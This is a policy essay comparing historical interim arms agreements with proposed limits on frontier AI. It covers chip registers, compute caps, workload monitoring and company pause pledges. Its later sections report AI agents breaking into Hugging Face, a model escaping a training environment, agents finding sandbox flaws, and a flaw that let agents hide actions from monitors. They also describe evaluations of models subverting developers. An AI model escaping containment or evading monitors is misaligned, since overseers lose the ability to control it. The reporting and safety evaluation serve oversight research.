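The new warheads also made a surprise attack more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, destroying all the other side's silos would take 2,000 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. If each carries ten, it would take 200 and leave the attacker with 800. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, concludes that leaving MIRVs unlimited and allowing modernisation made the arms race worse. It also shows that American officials disagreed about the danger. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought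 a successful Soviet strike on American silos would be extremely difficult, and the National Security Council's staff pointed out that American submarines would survive to retaliate.

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, later took them as a warning against interim measures in general. He said in 1984 that interim agreements and moratoria had tended to benefit the Soviet Union, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of his biography from Cornell University Press. The warhead counts support only part of this criticism. The United States added nearly 3,000 missile warheads during the five years, more than the Soviet Union did. But Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads, so the American advantage was temporary. A limit on warheads in 1972 would have preserved more of it, although satellites can count silos more easily than the warheads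 inside a missile.

### Observing an expired agreement

The Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977, according to an American negotiating draft held by the Ford Library, *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. In May of that year, American officials were warning that a new treaty might not be ready by October, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

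In late September, President Carter and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko were still bargaining. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Carter wanted to allow each side 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads, while Gromyko proposed 1,250 and called the difference very small. They also had to settle which new missiles each country could test and how to treat cruise missiles. With the expiry days away, Gromyko suggested leaving several of these questions to the delegations in Geneva.

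He could wait because both governments had found a way to avoid the default. That month, each announced that it would keep to the expired limits as long as the other did. Unlike a formal extension, the American statement did not need approval from Congress.

The United States did not carry out its threat to leave the ABM Treaty. It had shut down its only missile-defence site in 1976, so it would have gained little by withdrawing. It eventually left in June 2002 (Arms Control Association, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*), long after the 1977 deadline had ceased to matter.

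Carter and Brezhnev signed the fuller treaty, SALT II, which used Carter's figure of 1,200, in June 1979. The Senate never approved it, but both countries said they would observe it. In 1985 the United States retired the missile submarine Sam Rayburn to stay within the treaty's limit on missiles with multiple warheads (Norris and Cochran 1997, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*). President Reagan had accused the Soviet Union of violations, but that year he continued to observe the treaty on condition that Moscow showed similar restraint (FAS). In May 1986 he announced that the United States would stop basing its decisions on the SALT limits.

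Informal observance lasted longer than the five-year agreement. It was possible because each side could see the other's launchers and adding more would have been expensive. It also removed much of the pressure to finish the treaty on time.

### Oslo's interim period

On 13 September 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the first Oslo Accord, which provided for Palestinian self-government in parts of the West Bank and Gaza for up to five years. During that time the two sides would negotiate a permanent agreement on Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements, borders and security, with talks to begin by the start of the third year. The five years began with an agreement on Gaza and Jericho on 4 May 1994, so the deadline for a permanent agreement was 4 May 1999.

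The declaration did not specify what would happen if the parties had no final agreement by that date. The interim institutions had no successor, and nobody had the authority to decide in the parties' place. The declaration also did not freeze settlement building. A second agreement, in September 1995, prohibited steps that would change the status of the West Bank and Gaza before the final talks were complete. Palestinians argued that building settlements was such a step, Israel disagreed, and no independent body could rule on the dispute.

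The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, rose from about 110,000 in 1993 to more than 170,000 in 1999. Settlements were one of the questions left for the final talks, so this growth changed what the two sides were negotiating about. In Fearon's terms, it also affected their bargaining power, because every new neighbourhood made withdrawal harder for an Israeli government.

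As the deadline approached, Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, threatened to declare a state on 4 May. The United States and European governments urged him to wait, partly because Israel was about to hold an election. In late April the Palestinian leadership postponed the declaration. The interim arrangements continued after the deadline passed, and Israel still had full control of about 70 per cent of the West Bank. That September the two sides set a new deadline of September 2000. Their leaders failed to agree at Camp David in July 2000, and a Palestinian uprising began two months later.

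Israeli governments blamed the failure mainly on violence. Hamas and Islamic Jihad carried out suicide bombings from 1994, including a series in early 1996 that killed about 60 people. Israel accused Arafat of not disarming these groups and of releasing suspects. Benjamin Netanyahu, who was elected prime minister that May, said Israel would withdraw only if the Palestinians kept their promises. Israelis who had supported the process also pointed to Camp David, where they thought Arafat had rejected a serious offer of a state.

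Palestinians replied that Israel had used the interim period to strengthen its hold on the land. Besides the settlements, they cited late withdrawals and closures that kept workers from their jobs in Israel. In their view, the Camp David offer would have left them with a divided territory and too little authority in Jerusalem. They also noted that Israeli extremists had tried to stop the process by force. One killed 29 Muslim worshippers in Hebron in 1994, and another assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995.

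The bombings weakened Israeli public support for concessions, and settlement growth weakened Palestinian support. Because the two reinforced each other, it is hard to say how much either contributed to the failure. The lack of a default outcome had a clearer effect. After May 1999, Israel kept control of most of the land and all the borders, while the Palestinians had limited self-government and no date for anything more. Israel could therefore wait more easily, although waiting also exposed Israelis to continued violence.

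A freeze on settlements would have reduced this imbalance. But Rabin's government had only a narrow base in parliament and might not have survived a formal promise to stop all building. The negotiators may therefore have had to choose between an interim agreement without a freeze and no agreement.

### Standards before status in Kosovo

Kosovo was a Serbian province with an Albanian majority. After NATO's bombing campaign forced Serbian troops out in June 1999, the Security Council placed the province under UN administration and left its final status open. The Council set up the administration for an initial 12 months, to continue after that unless the Council decided otherwise. Any permanent member could therefore keep it in place with a veto. Russia, which opposed independence, could block a move toward it, and the United States could block a return to Serbian rule.

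In 2002 Michael Steiner, the head of the UN mission, made talks on status depend on progress in governing Kosovo. Under this policy, called "standards before status", Kosovo had to meet standards in eight areas:

- functioning democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of refugees and the rights of minorities
- the economy
- property rights
- dialogue with the Serbian government in Belgrade
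- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former guerrillas

The UN published detailed standards in December 2003. By then the United States and its partners had promised a review in mid-2005 that would decide whether talks could start.

The trigger had two faults. Many of the standards were matters of degree, so officials could always find some failure that justified further delay. Others required Serb cooperation, and Kosovo's Albanian leaders could not make Belgrade hold a dialogue or make Serb refugees return. Serbia had little reason to help, because meeting the standards would bring forward a decision it expected to lose. In October 2004 almost all Kosovo Serbs boycotted the parliamentary election, as the Serbian prime minister had urged.

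On 17 March 2004, after reports that Serbs had chased three Albanian boys into a river where they drowned, crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. UN police later said they had no evidence of a chase. In two days of rioting, 19 people died and more than 900 were injured. About 4,000 people, mostly Serbs, fled their homes. Rioters burned Orthodox churches and attacked UN property.

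The riots showed that Kosovo was far from meeting the standards on minority rights and freedom of movement. They also convinced many diplomats that waiting had become dangerous. Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat whom the UN asked to examine the situation, reported in 2004 that the policy lacked credibility. In a second report, in October 2005, he found that Kosovo had built new institutions, but that the courts were weak, organised crime and corruption were widespread, and few Serbs had returned. He still advised the UN to begin talks on status, because he thought there would never be a good moment and further delay would halt progress. The Security Council agreed that month.

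Eide in effect advised dropping the trigger. Critics could reasonably say that this rewarded the rioters, since the decision came closer after the violence even though the standards were still unmet. Eide argued that Kosovo's uncertain status was itself preventing progress. Investors stayed away, for example, and Serbs would not return to a place whose future they could not predict. If he was right, Kosovo could not have met some of the standards until after the decision they were supposed to trigger.

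Martti Ahtisaari, who had inspected the IRA's arms dumps, led the talks on Kosovo's status from 2006. Serbia offered wide autonomy, but the Kosovo Albanians insisted on independence. In March 2007 Ahtisaari recommended independence under international supervision, but he had no power to impose it, and Russia would not let the Security Council approve it. A further 120 days of talks ended in December without agreement. Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008. The United States and most EU members soon recognised it, but Serbia and Russia did not. Under the 1999 default, the UN mission would continue until the Council agreed to end it. The Council could not agree, so the mission remained, but it no longer governed most of Kosovo.

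### An arbitrator for Brčko

The talks that ended the Bosnian war in November 1995 nearly failed over Brčko, a river port in the north-east. The Dayton agreement divided Bosnia into a Bosniak-Croat Federation and a Serb entity, Republika Srpska. Brčko lay on the narrow corridor that joined the two halves of Republika Srpska. Serb forces had seized the town in 1992 and driven out most of its Bosniaks and Croats, who together had been a majority before the war. In the Federation's view, leaving the town to the Serbs would reward these expulsions, while the Serbs feared that losing it would cut their territory in two.

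The negotiators at Dayton gave the question to a tribunal of three arbitrators, which had a year to decide. Each entity appointed one arbitrator, and the president of the International Court of Justice chose the third, the American lawyer Roberts Owen, to preside. Under the tribunal's rules, Owen's decision would be final if the arbitrators could not form a majority, so neither entity could prevent a ruling by telling its arbitrator to disagree.

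The tribunal postponed its final award more than once:

1. In late 1996 it extended the original deadline by two months.
2. In February 1997 it left the Serbs in charge of the town for the time being, but placed the area under an international supervisor who could issue binding orders. His main tasks were to help refugees return and to organise local elections.
3. In March 1998 it postponed the decision to early 1999. Republika Srpska had a new and more cooperative government, and the tribunal wanted to see whether it would let more people return and set up a multi-ethnic administration.
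4. On 5 March 1999 it gave the town to neither side alone. The entire pre-war municipality became a self-governing district that belonged to both entities, under the sovereignty of Bosnia as a whole.

The district's statute took effect a year later, and the arrangement has lasted.

Conditions in Brčko changed under supervision while the tribunal waited, so the delays did not produce the drift seen under Oslo. Each postponement came with tasks that the supervisor could enforce, and the tribunal would consider the results. Both entities could still lose the town entirely, so both had a reason to cooperate. The Serbs held the town during the interim period, but they could not turn possession into ownership by refusing to negotiate. Even after the final award, the tribunal kept the power to take the district away from an entity that seriously obstructed the award and give it to the other.

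The process still met resistance, but war did not resume. In August 1997 Serb crowds in Brčko attacked American soldiers and international police. The Serb arbitrator refused to sign the final award, and the prime minister of Republika Srpska announced his resignation in protest, although he stayed in office.

Enforcement probably mattered as much as the tribunal's authority. In early 1999, NATO still had about 30,000 troops in Bosnia, there was an American base just outside Brčko, and both entities depended on foreign aid. Ahtisaari had a similar role in Kosovo but could only make a recommendation, which Russia was able to block. At Dayton, the parties had agreed to a binding ruling before they knew what it would be, when the alternative was more war.

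## Which interim limits on frontier AI could be verified

The SALT I freeze was possible because satellites could count missile silos. An interim limit on frontier AI also needs something that outsiders can count, and most proposals choose the specialised chips that train it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that chips are physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms. Five measures recur in the proposals:

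| Interim measure | What the operator declares | What inspectors measure | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of advanced chips | Who owns each chip and where it is | A random sample of the chips; factory output | Size and location of a country's stock | Feasible within a year |
| Inspection of declared data centres | Sites and equipment | Chips, cables, power use | Site layout and security; military uses | Works today |
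| Compute cap on training runs | Size of each run | Chip time that the declared work leaves unexplained | Size and timing of training runs | Simple to calculate, but depends on workload checks |
| Checks on declared workloads | Which program ran on which chips | Electric current, network traffic, repeated calculations | Weights, code and training data | Prototypes |
| Outside authorization to run | Planned use | Whether a chip has a valid licence | Future plans | Only proposed |

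### A register of chips

Under a chip register, data-centre operators would report which advanced chips they own and where they keep them, and update the entry after a sale. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate this as highly feasible and expect it to take less than a year. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions and gives a similar inventory a low rating, because there is no central body that could demand it. The ratings differ mainly because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement, while Krawec starts from existing institutions.

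Inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

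Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. They expect further work to trace many of the others and leave about a million unaccounted for. These may be scattered among small firms, but a government that fears its rival will not assume that they are. A million H100s in one place could perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

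Servers around the world could also locate chips by sending them signals and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km from the server. The owner would reveal only the chip's general area. However, each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect that key from a capable state. In 2024 they expected better-protected chips to take at least two more years.

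### Inspecting data centres and finding hidden ones

Inspectors at a declared site would count chips, check them against the register and leave cameras behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

As in Iran, inspectors at declared sites learn nothing about undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. At that size, the cooling equipment is unusually large for such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four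 smaller ones.

These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their 10-megawatt figure also comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

How much this gap matters depends on the size of the training run that the agreement forbids. The table assumes, as before, that H100s train at 40 per cent of their full speed:

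| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 79 years | 9.5 months |

Satellites would help verify a cap of 10^26 fairly well, because a site too small for them to find would need most of a year or longer to exceed it. A cap of 10^24 is stricter but much harder to verify, since a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed it in a month. Harack and colleagues also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to train one model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors could not safely ignore small sites even under a higher cap.

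### Accounting for the computation in a training run

To verify a compute cap, inspectors would compare the time that chips were available with the time they spent on declared work. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP per run and a data centre operates 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of full speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify that the chips spent more than 68 per cent of their time on permitted work, too little time remains for a forbidden run. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for 97 per cent.

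The calculation fails if the operator uses the chips more efficiently than the inspectors assume, or if the inspectors check each site and each quarter separately while a single training run spans several. The accounts also reveal when a company is training and on what scale, which its competitors would like to know. The main difficulty is verifying what the chips were doing during the hours the operator has accounted for.

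### Checking what the chips did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Governments could start on these three soon, but nobody knows how effective they would be against a state whose employees are loyal or afraid. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done.

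Several weak verification layers can together detect most violations. If three independent layers each detect 40 per cent of violations, together they detect 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. This is above the 75 per cent that a state had to detect to deter cheating in the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model. The combined rate would be much lower if a violator could evade all the layers with the same precaution.

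One technical check is to repeat part of the declared work. While training a model, the developer would record short codes calculated from its data and program. The codes do not reveal the data or program, but they no longer match if someone later changes either. A neutral data centre that both governments had helped to build and secure would then receive the data and program, check them against the codes and rerun a sample of the training. Neither government would see the data. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computers "a tall order", and Harack and colleagues list a plan for building them among the research still needed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record codes for all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, which would provide raw evidence for such checks, but it does not deal with undeclared clusters.

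Sensors outside the chip are further developed. During training, each update of the model's weights briefly changes the current the chip draws. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

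They then tested the software on four ways of disguising training, each of which made training considerably slower. Without earlier examples of the disguise being tested, the software still detected at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the four. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a rule specifically to detect the weight updates raised this to at least 98 per cent.

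*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a chip's supply current with a recording made during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to look for many chips raising alarms together. If someone corrupts the recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm.

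Both tests show that a government could gather useful evidence without trusting the operator's software. But each used a single chip, so they leave open how the method would perform across a data centre. The sensor is also a security risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and even the weights of AI models.

### Chips that need permission to run

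A stricter measure would make chips stop working unless an outside authority kept renewing their licence, which might cover a set period or a set amount of computation. Governments could also license training runs. Two of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require a licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP and forbid runs above 10^27.

Licensed chips would need fewer inspectors, because a chip without a licence would not run anywhere. This depends on hardware that neither side can tamper with. Harack and colleagues expect that new functions inside chips would take several years to become common, and note that outsiders cannot check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Scher and Thiergart instead describe placing a simpler, secure processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think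 engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Licensing would also make stopping the default, since the chips would stop if talks broke down and nobody renewed the licences. Whoever issued the licences could therefore threaten a rival's economy in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect an innocent state, but it would also let a violator's ally block action, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can.

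### Using inspectors in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras if the chips cannot report their location, and can restrict the cables connecting them if no sensor can reliably identify training. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could allow a group of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the building. The group could still serve customers, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code.

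The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. It is far easier to check that a chip is off than to check what it is calculating.

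Such access poses a serious security risk, because people who inspect cables and install cameras may also learn how a company builds its clusters, which military agencies use them and how well the weights are protected. The MIRI draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off between verification and security, and Harack and colleagues advise governments to reduce it by keeping AI data centres away from military equipment.

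Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. They disagree largely about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, while Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may also have to cover. If both are right, governments that need verification soon would have to accept intrusive inspections at first and replace some of them as better tools became available. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make compliance credible without forcing states or companies to reveal secrets.

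### How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

A compute cap limits how many operations developers use but not how well they use them, much as SALT I limited launchers and left warheads free. Suppose improved algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of r each year. A cap that stays fixed for t years then allows r^t times as much effective computation, meaning computation measured by what it could have achieved with the original algorithms. The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP:

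| Efficiency gain per year | Increase in effective computation over five years | Time until the cap allows what originally took 10^26 FLOP | Cap needed after five years to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3⁵ = 243 times | 4.2 years | 4 × 10^21 |
| 6 times | 6⁵ = 7,776 times | 2.6 years | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The rate of 3 is rounded from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which implies an efficiency gain of between 18 and 10,000 times over five years.

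The rate of 6 times a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They call the estimate highly uncertain and also give an alternative of 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Compounded over five years, that range runs from 243 to about 100 million, which is too wide to help anyone set a cap that far ahead.

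Progress may also not follow a constant yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain for very small runs of about 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20-fold. A single change, the switch to the transformer design that language models now use, accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. A cap might therefore stay effective for years and then weaken suddenly. A strict cap could also slow the progress that weakens it, because researchers would be unable to test new methods in large runs.

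Draft agreements address this partly by setting low initial caps on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list four drafts, with caps of 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's draft has the lowest cap, which is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Under MIRI's draft, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and the parties could change both thresholds later.

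Lowering the cap works only for a limited time. MIRI's draft would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, these chips could perform 4 × 10^21 FLOP in about a week and 1.3 × 10^20 in under six hours. After five years, a cap low enough to cancel efficiency gains would therefore forbid training runs that unmonitored chips could easily complete.

This is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms. It would rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers, because inspectors cannot count ideas. This would make the restrictions the hardest part of the agreement to verify. They would also be the most controversial part, because they are meant to cover only research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, but much research on efficiency also makes ordinary AI products cheaper. A short interim period makes the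 restrictions less necessary, since a one-year cap would erode by a factor of only about 3 to 6.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Proposals for AI agreements often borrow from nuclear ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material. Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. The most advanced ones come from a few factories, while many countries have uranium ore. Engineers can also build monitoring equipment into a chip.

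Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, but inspectors can distinguish these uses more easily in the nuclear case. They can use an instrument to distinguish uranium enriched for power stations from uranium enriched for a bomb. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Inspectors can measure the number of operations in a training run, but this is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do.

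Private ownership also makes inspection harder. Inspectors in Iran visited plants that the government controlled, but companies own most frontier AI chips and rent many of them to other companies. A government that signed an agreement would first need legal powers to let foreign inspectors into private buildings. The companies would also have to trust inspectors with secrets valuable to their competitors.

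Finished models are harder still to control. IAEA inspectors use a plant's starting stock, receipts and shipments to calculate how much nuclear material it should have left, and investigate if any is missing. This works because uranium cannot be copied, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, but that would not help with models already published or stolen.

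Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation in AI than in nuclear arms control. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could switch from serving customers to training and exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Monthly reports like those on Iran's freeze would arrive too late, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring or physical limits on how many chips can work together.

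## Pauses and pledges by AI companies and governments so far

No governments have yet agreed on an interim limit on frontier AI. So far, companies have made promises about their own training, six companies have signed a one-page accord with President Trump, and Washington and Beijing have reached an oral understanding. Most of these measures postpone a hard decision, but few specify what would trigger it or who outside the company or government would judge whether it was due.

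### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a bioweapon, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs before release. Other companies wrote similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares three early policies and finds that all of them include conditions for halting both development and release.

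Under these policies, the companies kept training their models and would freeze development only if a test result was bad. Arms control usually works in the opposite order, freezing a programme first and deciding its future later.

The certifiers were inside the companies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic would refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. At OpenAI, an advisory group reported to the company's leaders and a board committee.

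Anthropic also controlled the wording of the trigger. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that in March 2025 the company said it would add security protections before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" build chemical or biological weapons. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its safety levels. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth level, including detailed warning-sign tests, before it trained a model at the third. Obsolete found no such tests in the policy then in force. Anthropic replied that the policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, and that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text. The reply is accurate, but it shows that Anthropic could revise its own commitments, whereas Iran could not have rewritten the IAEA's checklist in 2016.

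Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The newsletter Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while less careful rivals carried on would not make anyone safer.

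Anthropic's reason is again the commitment problem, because a company that pauses alone makes a concession and gets nothing in return. But the new condition is least likely to lead to a pause when companies are closely matched. For example, two companies might be two months apart, each judging its newest model dangerous but willing to pause only with a six-month lead. Both would continue, although both might have preferred a joint pause.

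Under the new version, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report, on the risk from models that automate AI research, then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. Such a review gives outsiders more evidence than a company's own assurance, but a critical review does not trigger a pause.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

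OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and after another model got out of a closed training environment in September.

The first pause covered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its attempts are scored. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended this training for two weeks for models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI itself decided when to restart.

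In the broader September pause, OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning on its most capable models and their use inside the company. It said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still gave models limited access to the internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents had found no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

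OpenAI thus chose the trigger, ran the test and certified the result. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the event. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the repairs. METR and Redwood had found the flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year, so their report does not prove that the October restart was premature.

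OpenAI has kept one restriction from the pause. It now trains its most capable models without internet access, and intends to continue until it judges its safeguards adequate. This is a better default than the one in the company policies of 2023, because the restriction stays in place unless OpenAI lifts it. However, OpenAI still judges its own safeguards, and it would gain from lifting the restriction.

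### Safety cases as a condition for training

In September OpenAI also proposed that developers produce a safety case before further frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would have to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

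A safety case could be the trigger that the companies' pauses lacked, since a training run could not go ahead without one. But someone would have to decide whether the argument was good enough. Unlike the IAEA's checklist for Iran, a safety case requires reviewers to judge whether a model that behaved well in tests would also behave well elsewhere, and competent reviewers may disagree.

Breaking the argument into narrower claims would help. Under an agreement with OpenAI in November, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is to assess four:

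- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An evaluator can look for evidence against each of these, but finding no attempt cannot prove that none took place. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, so they may eventually help decide whether training goes ahead.

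### Asking for a brake before deciding to use it

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks governments to support tools for pacing AI development. This request almost entirely defers the decision to slow down, because a government can pay for such tools, including ways to verify a limit, without promising to use them.

There is a good argument for starting with pacing tools, because people who disagree about whether AI should slow down can still agree that it ought to be possible. A decision to slow down would also mean little if nobody could verify it. The joint American and Soviet experiment of 1988 came before ratification too, but both countries were already observing an agreed limit. Supporting pacing tools would leave the level of any limit and the conditions for imposing it to later talks, and companies would keep training larger models in the meantime.

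Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September when he called for slower development of advanced models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with outside evaluators inside AI companies as the first step. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised on 12 September to do the same.

### Whether the companies have let evaluators in

Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model alone.

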